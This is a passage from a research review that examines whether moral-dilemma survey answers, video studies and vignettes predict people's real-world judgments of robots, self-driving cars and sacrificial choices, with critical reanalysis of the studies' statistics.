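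Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. Participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and they wavered most when their other answers suggested they had little preference between the two patients. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found average instability of 6% to 20% among 404 people, again higher for harder choices. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired or working out what they thought, and we can't tell which from their choices alone. The 404 were those who stayed in the study out of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, so a typical participant may be less consistent.

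One answer to a difficult dilemma is therefore weak evidence about the person who gave it. An average is more reliable, because people who switch in one direction partly offset those who switch in the other. If every answer has the same chance, e, of being the opposite of the person's real preference, the measured AMCE is the true AMCE multiplied by (1 − 2e). A 14% reversal rate implies that e is about 7.6%, so the multiplier is 0.85. If visitors had always answered consistently, the Moral Machine's 0.49 for sparing the young would have been about 0.58.

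Random switching therefore makes a preference look weaker than it is but can't reverse it. This reasoning doesn't cover changes that push everyone the same way, as news that a self-driving car had killed a child might. It also doesn't help much with close results. Boerstler and colleagues warn against inferring a majority preference from one of their pairs, in which participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time. None of these three studies asked about self-driving cars, so the figures for the Moral Machine are only an illustration.

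### Which preferences survive

The preference for saving more lives is the only one found in all three question formats: two options, an added equality option, and sliders. It also gets stronger as the number of lives rises. It is weaker when the respondent's own safety is at stake, since people would rather buy a car that protects its occupants and often protect themselves when they take the place of a passenger or pedestrian. The preference for saving humans over pets may be just as robust, but Bigman and Gray didn't test it.

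The case for sparing people who cross legally is weaker, because a bare majority favored sparing them under one wording but not under another. People show preferences based on gender, fitness and status when they have to choose, but mostly reject them when they don't have to, which is a good reason to leave these preferences out of any list of what the public wants from a car.

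## Do judgments of text and video stories match judgments of a robot in the room?

People's average ratings of how good or bad an act is tend to be similar whether they see a robot on video or meet it in person. Their judgments of responsibility match less well. Both findings are tentative because the live studies are small and none of the paired studies below randomly assigned people to watch a video or meet the robot.

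### The same script on screen and in the room

The closest comparison comes from two American studies run in parallel, one online and one in a laboratory. The online study had 402 participants from a survey panel, roughly matched to the US population by age, sex and politics. They watched videos of an agent called Ray, who was either a RoboThespian, a large humanoid robot with white body shells and a female American voice, or a young woman who spoke at a similar pace and tone.

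An off-screen narrator read Ray seven dilemmas, and Ray said what it or she would do and why. Six covered the kinds of wrong in moral foundations theory, and the seventh concerned only manners. Banks and Koban describe a similar set for the same type of robot in *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*. In one dilemma from that set, Ray finds the answers to a test it must pass to keep its job, and either throws them away or studies them. In another, a human trafficker pressures Ray into buying a person, whom Ray either frees or locks up.

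Each participant in the online study watched videos in which Ray either always gave the good answer or always gave the bad one. After each video, they rated on seven-point scales how good the behaviour was and how responsible Ray was for it.

In the laboratory, 92 residents of a southwestern US city met Ray, who was a robot for 58 of them and a woman for the other 34. Participants sat about eight feet from Ray, read each dilemma aloud from a card, listened to the answer and filled in a paper form. This was a Wizard of Oz study, meaning that a hidden person controlled the robot. If a participant responded to an answer, Ray gave a prepared neutral reply, such as "I'm not sure. I would have to think about that."

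Online and laboratory judgments of good and bad answers largely matched. Online, participants rated good answers above bad ones in all seven dilemmas, and whether the robot or the woman gave them made almost no difference. The laboratory results were much the same, except that participants didn't clearly rate the good answer above the bad one in the loyalty dilemma.

In the laboratory, participants held Ray more responsible for bad answers than for good ones, again except for loyalty. Online, responsibility ratings for good and bad answers differed only for fairness and purity, and only negligibly. But the laboratory pattern applied to the woman as well as the robot, so meeting in person seems to change how people judge anyone, not robots in particular.

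The one clear sign that people treated the robot differently in person was in the fairness dilemma. They rated the robot 6.3 for playing fair and 2.1 for cheating, while the woman got 4.9 and 4.4. The gap was 4.2 points for the robot and 0.6 for the woman, which is not a small difference on a seven-point scale, although the paper calls the effect small. Participants may have been reluctant to give a low rating to a person sitting across from them. The woman's two averages each come from about 17 people whose ratings varied widely, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

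### What else changed between the two studies

The researcher acknowledges several differences between the studies besides Ray's presence.

The participants came from different populations. The laboratory volunteers lived in a community that, according to the researcher, values rugged individualism and personal responsibility. That alone could explain why they held Ray more responsible for bad answers. The robot was too large to take apart between sessions, so earlier volunteers met the robot and later ones met the woman. Anything that changed over those weeks, including who was still willing to sign up, could affect the comparison between the robot and the woman.

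The experimenter stayed in the room for safety, and people may answer differently when someone is watching. The laboratory participants also asked Ray the questions themselves, while the online participants only watched. If the live setting changed the responsibility ratings, the cause could be either being near Ray or talking to Ray.

The recruitment notices advertised a study on the "morality of robots and humans", so anyone who had read one could guess that the researcher wanted to compare the two.

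Within the laboratory, however, the researcher assigned good and bad answers at random, so the finding that these 92 people held Ray more responsible for bad answers is sound. The reason for the contrast with the online study remains unknown.

### How large a difference could 92 people reveal?

When a small study finds no difference between a robot and a human, the difference may just be too small for it to detect. A standard calculation gives the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of people's answers). For groups of 58 and 34, it is:

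(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/58 + 1/34) = 0.60

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The researcher used a stricter threshold of 0.008 because the study tested six moral foundations. This replaces 1.96 with 2.65 and raises the smallest detectable difference to about 0.75 standard deviations. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, people would have to rate the robot more than a full point above or below the woman for the study to reliably detect a difference.

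It is even harder to detect whether the gap between good and bad answers differs between the robot and the woman, because that splits the participants into four groups. The difference would have to be about 1.2 standard deviations to be detected at the 5% threshold, and 1.5 at the stricter one. The human-robot asymmetry in the coal-mine story is a difference of this kind. It is about 14 points, or less than half a standard deviation, so the laboratory study would almost certainly have missed an asymmetry of that size.

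Sample size also makes the finding about responsibility more convincing. With 92 people split about evenly between good and bad answers, a gap had to exceed half a standard deviation to pass the strict threshold. The online study had more than four times as many participants, so it would very probably have detected a gap that large. Something about the laboratory study did change the answers, whether it was Ray's presence, the conversation, the experimenter or the participants themselves.

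### Average ratings usually match

In another pair of studies, Banks and Koban tested whether people judge a robot differently after it explains its principles. Ray told each participant that it always did what was good, what was logical, what was normal, what helped itself or what helped others. It then described seven situations in which it had done something morally ambiguous. Banks and Koban showed 410 people the videos, then repeated the study in person with 76 students, who sat in groups of up to six with dividers between them. The in-person study ended early because of COVID-19.

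Ray's stated principle made almost no difference in either setting, but this match is not very informative. With about 15 students for each principle, the live study could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more between any two principles. Many participants also hadn't taken in the principle. When asked to pick it from a list, 66% of the online participants chose correctly straight after hearing it, compared with 51% of the students at the end of their session.

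The average ratings of Ray's behaviour are more useful. The table shows how good participants thought it was, from 1 to 7.

| What Ray described | Video | In person |
|---|---|---|
| Harming someone to protect friends | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| Cheating at trivia against a cheat | 3.80 | 3.19 |
| Defying one boss to respect another | 4.45 | 4.24 |
| Breaking one promise to keep another | 4.52 | 4.60 |
| Altering its insides to preserve its outer shape | 4.60 | 4.23 |
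| Freeing a trapped child and trapping the bully | 4.82 | 3.76 |
| Queuing properly but humming annoyingly | 4.80 | 5.39 |

People rated the trivia cheating worst both online and in person, and the order of the other ratings was broadly similar except for the trapped bully. Similar shares said they trusted Ray, 59% online and 62% in person. But the students, who took part in person, rated the trapping of the bully more than a point lower, a difference far too large to be chance. The online participants were 46 years old on average and the students 21, so age or education could explain the difference as easily as the robot's presence.

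Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021), in *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, made a better comparison because they recruited Dutch participants for both the video and in-person settings. A small humanoid robot called Nao tells the coal-mine story as something that happened to it, saying that it did not flip the switch and that four miners died. Nao either reports this matter-of-factly or looks down, lights its eyes blue and says it feels guilty and ashamed. The researchers showed videos of Nao to 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people, then had another 106 people in the Netherlands sit alone with the robot while experimenters controlled it from another room.

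The two Dutch samples gave almost identical ratings of Nao's mind. On average, online participants rated the remorseful robot's ability to think and plan at 5.04 out of 7, and laboratory participants rated it at 5.02. Their average ratings of its ability to feel were 3.68 and 3.79. Ratings of the matter-of-fact robot were similarly close, at 3.87 and 3.80 for thinking and 2.06 and 2.20 for feeling. This is the closest match in any of the paired studies, though it concerns the robot's perceived mind, not whether the robot did wrong.

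The paper also reports that only 25% of the Dutch online participants and 35% of the Americans said they would flip the switch themselves, compared with 67% in the laboratory. The online figures are unusual, because most participants in other studies of such stories want the agent to act. The paper may have swapped the two answers, so the gap may not show that meeting a robot changes people's moral views.

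In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks studied first meetings with a robot that does nothing morally significant. Participants said how far they agreed that the robot, or a woman used for comparison, has a mind, is capable of morality, can feel pain and is trustworthy. The robot averaged between 2.8 and 3.0 across the four statements in an online study with 400 people, and 3.0 in a live study with 42 students. But the woman's average fell from between 5.3 and 5.7 online to 4.1 in person. Participants who met her generally described her as awkward, probably because she was imitating the robot's behaviour.

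The gap between the human's and the robot's ratings shrank by more than half, even though the robot's rating hadn't changed. When a comparison of humans and robots gives different results in video and in real life, this may be because people rate the human differently.

### Answers that go together on screen but not in person

Even if the averages match, the relationships between people's answers may differ. Banks asked whether people judge a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness separately or form one quick impression of all three, which the paper calls a moral mind heuristic.

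The online results suggested that the four answers reflected a single impression. The study measured how well the answers went together using omega, a statistic that is near 1 when people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly too. For the robot, omega was 0.80 online. In person, it was only 0.56, no two of the four answers were significantly correlated, and Banks abandoned the planned analysis.

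Participants in the live study often mentioned the robot's hissing air-powered "muscles" and its staring or darting eyes. Banks suggests that the noise and the eyes distracted them, or that people treat a robot on video as a character but a robot in the room as something they don't yet know how to deal with. Banks warns that claims about real encounters may be less valid when they are based on studies using text, photos or videos.

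The warning is reasonable, but this study is weak evidence for it. If half of the 42 students met the robot, a correlation had to exceed about 0.43 to be significant. The online correlations for the robot ranged from 0.24 to 0.62, so some of them would probably have missed significance in a group this small even if the underlying relationships were the same. Two thirds of the students were studying information science, and they may think about robots differently from the general public.

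Lee and colleagues' claim that people punish robots online but not offline also needs careful reading. The paper gives no average punishment ratings for the laboratory that would show whether online participants chose more punishment, as the claim seems to suggest. Online participants also didn't rate punishment above blame. For the miners' deaths, the Americans gave Nao 3.1 out of 7 for blame and 2.6 for punishment, and the Dutch gave it 2.6 and 2.2.

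The researchers tested whether participants' views of Nao's ability to think and feel predicted how much they blamed or punished it. The relationship was statistically significant for punishment but not for blame in both online studies, and for neither in the laboratory. The Dutch online result only just passed the 5% threshold (p = .049), and the researchers did not test whether the relationship differed between the online and laboratory settings. The study also can't show whether people would be more or less inclined to punish a robot they had met.

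The problem is more extreme in the laboratory study with 92 people. The researcher concluded that a human earns trust by being both good and responsible, while a robot must be good but gets no credit for it. For the woman, the analysis related 14 ratings of her behaviour to six overall judgments of her, used data from at most 34 people, and explained 99.9% of the shared variation. An analysis this flexible will fit almost any data when it has so few people and so many variables, so the 99.9% is a reason for suspicion.

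### Responsibility in imagined and real encounters

Combining many studies can partly overcome the problem of small samples. The preprint *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared how people deal with an artificial agent and with a human who performs equally well. The agents included robots, chatbots and virtual humans. The review's calculations used 146 of the studies.

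Across eight studies, people behaved less morally towards artificial agents than towards humans, or felt less guilt about their behaviour, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. These studies measured how people treat machines, and people who feel no guilt about cheating a robot may still be angry when a robot cheats them.

In 12 studies, people gave artificial agents less credit or blame for what happened than they gave humans, by 0.51 standard deviations on average. The difference was 0.63 in the nine online studies, where participants imagined an encounter, but only 0.19 and not statistically significant in the three laboratory studies, where participants dealt with the agent in real time.

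The review found a significant difference between the two groups of studies (p = .007), but this is weak evidence that stories exaggerate the gap threefold. The review tested many possible influences one at a time and included only three laboratory studies. The confidence interval for those three studies extends from 0.59 lower responsibility for agents to 0.21 higher, so it nearly reaches the online average. Every imagined encounter also took place online and every real one in a laboratory, so the review can't separate the effect of imagining from the effect of the setting or the participants.

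Zhou and colleagues also excluded studies in which participants only observed what happened to others. In the imagined encounters they reviewed, participants were part of the story, for example as customers, whereas participants who read the coal-mine story judge strangers. The review's findings may not apply to stories like the coal-mine one, or to today's chatbots, since none of the reviewed studies used generative AI.

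The gap between how people rate machines and humans can be wider when they meet them in person. People who met their partner face to face rated agents 1.25 standard deviations below humans on the ability to act intentionally, compared with 0.37 when they communicated through a computer. For competence, the gaps were 0.71 and 0.28. Meeting in person may make both a robot's limits and a person's abilities more obvious.

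### A robot that costs you $20

In most of the paired studies, participants judge a story told by a robot in the room rather than something they see it do. Ray says what it would do in a dilemma, and Nao recounts a mining accident that participants presumably know never happened. These studies therefore test whether hearing the story from a robot in the room changes people's judgments, but not whether witnessing or suffering a wrong does.

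In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), a robot treated the participants themselves unfairly. Forty undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that a hidden researcher controlled. According to a press release from the University of Washington, they made small talk and then had two minutes to find objects from a list. Anyone who found seven would win $20. They all found enough, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five and denied them the prize.

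Most participants argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating. In interviews afterwards, 65% held it at least partly accountable. On average, they considered it less accountable than a human would be but more accountable than a vending machine.

In Malle and Scheutz's coal-mine experiments, between 23% and 35.5% of participants rejected the idea of blaming a machine. Similarly, 35% of the students in Kahn and colleagues' study did not hold Robovie accountable at all. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because Kahn and colleagues questioned people for 50 minutes about a lost prize, while the coal-mine participants typed a line or two about a death. Kahn and colleagues also had only 40 students, so the true share who would hold Robovie accountable could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%.

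*Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists separate sets of interview questions about Robovie, a vending machine and a human, which suggests that the students only imagined the last two. If so, they were comparing a robot that had just cost them $20 with a person who had cost them nothing. If a real loss makes people harsher, they should have judged Robovie more harshly, yet they still considered it less accountable than a human. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that people held agents less responsible in imagined encounters, but we don't know what the students would have said about a person who had really cheated them.

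### What a clean test would look like

To test whether stories predict reactions to a robot in the room, researchers would need to recruit all participants from the same population and have them come to the same building. They would then randomly assign each participant to read about an incident, watch it on video or experience it in person, and randomly vary whether a robot or a human caused it. The incident should be a small but real wrong, such as a miscount that costs somebody $5. The human should behave like an ordinary person, because a person imitating a robot can seem strange. Participants would answer the same questions in private, with a text box for anyone who thinks a robot can't deserve blame.

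Adding two more groups would separate the effect of the robot's presence from the effect of interacting with it. One group would talk to the robot over live video, and the other would sit in the room and watch it interact with someone else.

The test would need about 126 people in each of four groups, or roughly 500 in total, half of them in live sessions. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting whether the gap in blame between robot and human differs by half a standard deviation between the text and live versions. For the same chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, they would need about 2,000 people. They should also decide in advance how small a difference counts as a match, so that nobody can present a failure to find a difference as proof that there isn't one.

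Even this would compare only averages. None of the paired studies questioned the same people in both settings, so nobody knows whether those who judge a robot most harshly in a story are also the harshest in person. To find out, researchers could have the same participants read about one incident and live through a similar one a few weeks later, with half doing the two in the opposite order. Another group should read a story both times, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people's answers change from week to week even when the setting doesn't. If answers change no more between reading and living through an incident than between two readings, the setting probably makes little difference.

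## Do answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict choices with real consequences?

Answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict real choices only weakly. People who favour sacrificing one person to save several on a questionnaire seem somewhat more likely to do it when the harm is real, but the link is not strong enough to predict what a particular person will do. Average responses can also differ between hypothetical and real dilemmas, and the direction of the difference varies. Almost all of this research is about what people do themselves, not how they react when a machine does it.

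### The complaint about trolley problems

In *Revisiting External Validity*, Bauman and colleagues (2014) complained that sacrificial dilemmas are hard to take seriously, unrealistic, and unlike the moral situations people normally face. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) agrees that they are unrealistic but thinks similar trade-offs are more common than they seem. For example, a manager may close one small unit to save the rest of a company's jobs, and doctors have to decide whom to treat first.

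An unrealistic dilemma might still predict real choices, just as an optician's letter chart predicts fairly well who can read a motorway sign. To test this, researchers have to compare participants' answers with choices they believe will have real consequences. Researchers can't put human lives at stake, so they have used mice, painful but safe electric shocks, and small amounts of money.

### Five mice or one

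In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave students an online questionnaire with ten hypothetical dilemmas. One to two weeks later, each student came alone to a laboratory and saw an electroshock machine connected to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students only learned this afterwards.

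"Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys" (2018) reports an experiment in which students were told that five caged mice would get a painful electric shock unless they pressed a button to shock a mouse in another cage instead. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation, and 66% of them said they would press it.

Students' questionnaire answers didn't clearly predict who pressed the button. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that favouring sacrifice on paper made no difference to the odds of acting. The ratio was 2.14 for students who only imagined the mice and 1.35 for those who faced them, and the latter was not statistically distinguishable from 1 (p = .41). The answers did predict how students felt about the real decision. Those who favoured sacrifice reported less doubt and discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they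 did so sooner.

It is unclear how real the dilemma felt to the students. Afterwards, they rated their certainty that no shock would come at 55% on average, so many must have suspected a trick. But only 12 were completely certain, and excluding them didn't change the results. Most students also felt very uncomfortable, which suggests they didn't think the mice were safe.

### Was there really no link?

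Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data and found weak signs of a link. The questionnaire had asked students to rate both sacrificing the one and refusing to, and the original analysis treated these ratings as separate predictors. Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other, because a student at the button has to choose between the two options. The odds ratio rose to 1.56 (p = .077). They concluded that the data provide neither strong evidence for a link nor any evidence against one.

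Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied that the subtraction discards information, because someone who finds both options acceptable gets the same score as someone who finds both appalling. They also calculated that the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one among students who imagined the mice (an odds ratio of 2.14). The 97% figure is hard to reconcile with the published result, which implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.7 to 2.7. With an estimate that imprecise, the chance was closer to 55%.

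The interval also includes 2.14, so the questionnaire may have predicted real choices just as well as imagined ones. Evans and Brandt tested this directly in another commentary and found no significant difference between the questionnaire's links to real and imagined choices. Bostyn and Roets accept that their study was too small to settle the question.

Timing could also explain some of the difference. The students who imagined the mice apparently did so in the same sitting as the questionnaire, while the others made their choice at least a week later. Some people reverse their answers to hypothetical dilemmas within a week, so the questionnaire would probably have predicted the later choice less well even if that dilemma had also been hypothetical.

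### More willing with mice, less willing with meals

In a 2014 experiment by Gold, Colman and Pulford, people were less willing to sacrifice one for the many when the consequences were real than when they were hypothetical. The mouse experiment might suggest the opposite. Participants in the 2014 experiment could click a switch to save the meals of five children in a Ugandan orphanage, but one other child would then lose a meal.

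| Experiment | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Mice and electric shocks | 66% | 84% |
| Orphanage meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Orphanage meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets point out that the experiment itself had donated the meals, so the children were better off whatever the participants did. The children were also on another continent and would feel the effects weeks later, whereas the mice were in the room. Any of these differences could matter, as could the difference between mice and children. Until researchers vary them one at a time, nobody can estimate the share of people who will act by adjusting the share who say they would.

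The gap also appears outside sacrificial dilemmas. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 study by FeldmanHall and co-authors, in which people were more willing to harm others for money when the money and the harm were real than when both were imaginary.

### Judging is not choosing

Some critics thought the mouse experiment measured the wrong thing. It compared what people said they would do with what other people did, but it didn't measure whether participants thought pressing the button was right. Someone may be unable to do what they think is right, or may do something they think is wrong.

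Most people will never have to decide who gets hurt by a runaway train, but they often judge others who have made hard decisions. Bostyn and Roets agree that hypothetical dilemmas are useful for studying these judgments, even if they don't predict behaviour. This defence applies well to studies using the coal-mine story, because participants judge a repairman or a robot and aren't asked to operate the switch themselves. However, they might judge a real accident differently.

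Plunkett and Greene argue that predicting behaviour was never the main purpose of trolley problems. Most people approve of diverting a trolley towards one person but disapprove of pushing someone in front of it, although the number of deaths is the same. Psychologists can use that contrast to study how moral thinking works in general. Plunkett and Greene compare complaining that the dilemmas don't predict individual behaviour to complaining that an optical illusion doesn't measure how sharp someone's eyesight is.

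That is a fair defence of using the dilemmas in psychological research, but it gives less support for using the answers to predict how the public will behave around machines.

### Painful shocks for people

Bostyn and a larger team then replaced the mice with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants across two studies each met three people working with the researchers. Two of the three were about to receive a painful electric shock, and the participant could let this happen or have the third person shocked instead. Unlike in the mouse study, the shocks were real. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Hypotheticals*, reported on 438 participants, apparently those in the first study.

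Bostyn, in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, describes an experiment whose participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks before. In the laboratory, they could do nothing, but to redirect the shock they had to approach the third person, make eye contact and push a button on that person's shoulder.

The earlier answers predicted what people chose, "moderately" according to the paper, though Bostyn's own article for general readers calls the connection "only very modest". Both descriptions could fit the same result, because a link that psychologists consider respectable may still be of little use for predicting one person's choice.

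By a common convention, psychologists call a correlation of 0.1 small and one of 0.3 moderate. Suppose that half of a group favour redirecting the shock on paper and half redirect it in the laboratory. If r is the correlation between the two, the share of people whose answer points the wrong way is:

(1 − r) / 2

With a correlation of 0.3, the questionnaire would misclassify 35 people out of 100. Tossing a coin would misclassify 50, so the questionnaire helps, but it is not accurate enough to rely on for any one person. With a correlation of 0.1, it would misclassify 45.

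A questionnaire that predicts choices only weakly is even less useful when most people act alike, because it can hardly improve on guessing that everyone will make the same choice. In the mouse experiment, guessing that every student would press the button would have been wrong only 16% of the time.

### The second round

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly.

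Bostyn writes that participants' first choice did not predict their second. Two thirds of participants chose the same option both times, which is about what chance would produce. If about 79% of people pick the more popular option each time, two unrelated choices will match about 67% of the time (0.79² + 0.21² = 0.67).

These reversals differ from the ones Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found when people answered the same questions a week apart. Few of those participants gave a reason for changing their minds, but many in the shock experiment had a good one, because by the second round some people had already received shocks and others hadn't. Most vignettes describe a single event with no history, so they can't show whether people care about whose turn it is to be harmed.

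Participants also gave reasons that don't fit the usual choice between saving the most people and refusing to do harm. Some thought the pair should take the shock because they at least had each other. Others wanted to leave the outcome to fate so they wouldn't be responsible for choosing the victim. In a vignette with a yes-or-no answer, both would count as refusing to sacrifice one for the many.

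How close participants stood to the people they might harm made no significant difference to their choices. Yet *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports on research in which people were less willing to sacrifice someone who felt physically close. The studies may differ too much to compare directly, but the effect of distance is worth testing with real consequences before researchers rely on it.

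### A virtual train

Virtual reality can make a dilemma more lifelike than a written story without harming anyone. Medical Xpress (2011) describes an experiment in which 147 people wore headsets and stood at a virtual railway switch. A boxcar was heading for five hikers in a steep ravine, and participants could use a joystick to send it towards a single hiker instead. Most participants (133, or 90.5%) diverted it. According to Scientific American's *Killing 1 Person to Save 5*, this matched the results of earlier studies without the simulation.

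Bostyn and colleagues cite virtual-reality studies in which people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several than they were in text versions. The mouse result went in the same direction, but this agreement doesn't show that virtual reality reveals how people would really behave. Virtual reality makes a dilemma more vivid and may show how people react when they have to act quickly, but the participants knew that nobody would die, as they did in Kallioinen and colleagues' study of a self-driving car on a virtual street.

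### A dollar on the tracks

Dickinson replaced the people on the trolley tracks with bags of money. Each bag stood for another participant's $1 bonus, and the trolley would destroy any bag it hit. The 301 participants decided whether to pull the lever in 15 scenarios, with up to five bags on each track. They knew that a random draw would make some of their decisions real, and that the person deciding would keep their own dollar either way.

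All the participants had answered hypothetical life-and-death versions of the dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had always chosen to lose fewer lives were 13 percentage points more likely to always choose to destroy fewer bonuses. The link held over several years, which suggests that the answers reflect something fairly stable about people.

The evidence is weaker for true sacrificial dilemmas, which had at least one bag on each track. The difference here was only 7 points and just missed significance even with a one-sided test (p = .058). Around 87% of participants always destroyed the smaller number of bonuses in these scenarios, so there was little variation for their earlier answers to predict.

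Dickinson also gave participants a cognitive reflection test, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer to see whether people stop and think. High scorers were less likely than others to minimise deaths consistently in the hypothetical dilemmas, but more likely to minimise losses consistently when the money was real. Hypothetical answers alone would therefore have suggested the wrong direction for this relationship, at least for choices about money.

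Losing a $1 bonus is a very mild harm, and people may treat it as an arithmetic problem rather than a moral one. The sample was also unusual, because about 80% of participants came from the two ends of a scale that compares traits such as narcissism and sadism with traits such as faith in humanity. Still, these results and those of the shock experiment both indicate that hypothetical answers give a little information about real choices.

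### Letting a machine do the lying

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) summarises experiments by Köbis and co-authors in which people could lie to earn more real money. People were more dishonest when they delegated the task to an AI than when they did it themselves, especially if they could give the AI a goal or choose its training data instead of writing explicit rules. A vague goal such as making more money lets people benefit from a lie without asking for one.

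People used machines to cheat when they could make money by delegating, even though Bigman and Gray's participants generally disapproved of machines making moral decisions. These findings are compatible because they come from different people and different decisions. A person could easily object to a computer deciding who lives and still let one exaggerate their earnings. But a company would learn little about how its customers would use an AI system by asking whether they approve of machines making moral decisions.

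### Paying to punish someone who followed an AI

Leib and colleagues then tested whether people punish selfishness differently when an AI recommended it. They first asked 60 people to choose between keeping 100 points (worth £4) for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Before choosing, some received advice from another person or GPT-4 to be either selfish or generous.

The main experiment had 633 American participants, who read about these choices and could punish the people who had made them. Each participant had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on each decision, and each point spent took three from the person being punished. The researchers carried out one punishment choice for a randomly selected 10% of participants, so any choice might cost both people money.

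Earlier studies, most of which used hypothetical scenarios, had found that people blame machines less than humans for the same wrong. The researchers reasoned that this would leave more blame for the person who followed a machine's advice, so they expected people to punish someone more for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human.

Participants spent almost the same amount on punishing people who had followed selfish advice from the AI (4.33 points on average) as on punishing those who had followed a human (4.35). The confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about a third of a point, so the lack of a clear difference isn't just due to a small sample. The content of the advice mattered much more than its source. Participants spent 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without any advice, and just over 6 when the person had ignored advice to be generous.

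The same participants divided responsibility between the person and the adviser on a scale from 0 (all the person's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for the AI. Participants held people slightly more responsible for following an AI than a human, as the hypothetical studies would suggest, but didn't punish them more.

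Leib and colleagues call this a gap between perception and behaviour, but two points out of 100 is a tiny difference. People might have acted fully on a difference that small and still spent almost the same number of points. The questions also differed in more than cost, because one asked participants to divide responsibility between two parties and the other let them punish only one of those parties. They therefore had less reason to think about the adviser when punishing.

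The design may also have reduced any difference in punishment. Every participant judged both people who had followed a human's advice and people who had followed an AI's, and could easily have decided that it was only fair to treat them alike. Participants who saw only one kind of adviser might have punished differently.

### Reacting to what a machine did

In the mouse, shock and trolley experiments, researchers compared what people say they would do with what they do. In the coal-mine story and most other studies of machine morality, participants instead judge an act that another person or a machine has already carried out. People who are bad at predicting their own behaviour aren't necessarily bad at predicting their anger. For example, a student who wrongly thought she would never shock the single mouse might know exactly how she would feel about a robot that did.

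People's answers may also predict their own choices but not their reactions to a machine's. Someone may do what they said they would at the switch, then be surprised by how furious they are when a machine makes the same choice about their own child. Even a perfect match between hypothetical and real choices in the shock experiment would not rule this out.

Leib and colleagues come closest to testing how people react to a machine when something is at stake, but their participants could punish only the human who took its advice. Punishing the AI itself would have been difficult to arrange because it has no earnings to lose. Researchers could give it a balance to deduct from, but someone would ultimately have to receive or lose that money. Leib and colleagues note that how an experiment handles such payments affects how people treat the machine. A participant who takes £2 from an AI may be punishing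 the machine, its developer or nobody, depending on what they think happens to the money.

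## Do blame judgments in vignettes match reactions to real accidents and incidents?

Blame judgments in vignettes match reactions to real accidents and incidents only loosely. When people read about a crash in which a car and its driver both made mistakes, they tend to blame the driver more, and the aftermath of some real crashes has been similar. But other vignette studies predict that people will judge the machine more harshly, so almost any real reaction would fit one prediction or the other. Researchers also can't rerun a real crash with a human in the machine's place to compare the reactions.

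### One driver or two

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five studies about cars in which either a human or a computer drives while the other watches and is supposed to step in if something goes wrong. In the most important vignette, the one driving heads towards a pedestrian, the one watching fails to swerve, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated how much each was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

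In the first two studies, the human's ratings were about 17 points higher than the machine's. The machine was also rated lower than when it drove alone. In the second study, a fully automated car averaged 75.6 points, compared with 59.5 when a human was supposed to watch it and 48.5 when it was supposed to watch a human. These figures combine blame with a similar question about who caused the death. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, also reports that people considered the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain the gap.

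The gap shrank in the later studies, which presented the story as a realistic newspaper article. It was 10.7 points in the fourth study, with 375 people, and only 2.6 points (95% confidence interval about 0.9 to 4.3) in the fifth, with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. People blamed the human more in 33 of the 40 demographic groups, so the effect is probably real. But Awad and Levine predict that juries will let manufacturers off too easily, and a gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak evidence for that.

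By contrast, *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers overall. In two studies, 515 participants read several stories in which a driver makes a mistake and crashes. The driver was a human for some participants and a machine for others. The paper's statistics for the second study imply a difference in blame of roughly 5 or 6 points per story. The difficulty of the situation had a much larger effect, with average blame falling from about 73 points for a mistake in a simple situation to 47 in a complex one.

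Awad worked on both papers, and most of the disagreement comes from their designs. Franklin and colleagues' stories have one driver, so participants can't blame anyone else in the car. Awad and Levine's key story always includes a human who should have prevented the death. Awad and Levine's participants also rated both drivers in the same crash, which encouraged them to decide who was worse, while Franklin and colleagues' participants each rated only a human or only a machine.

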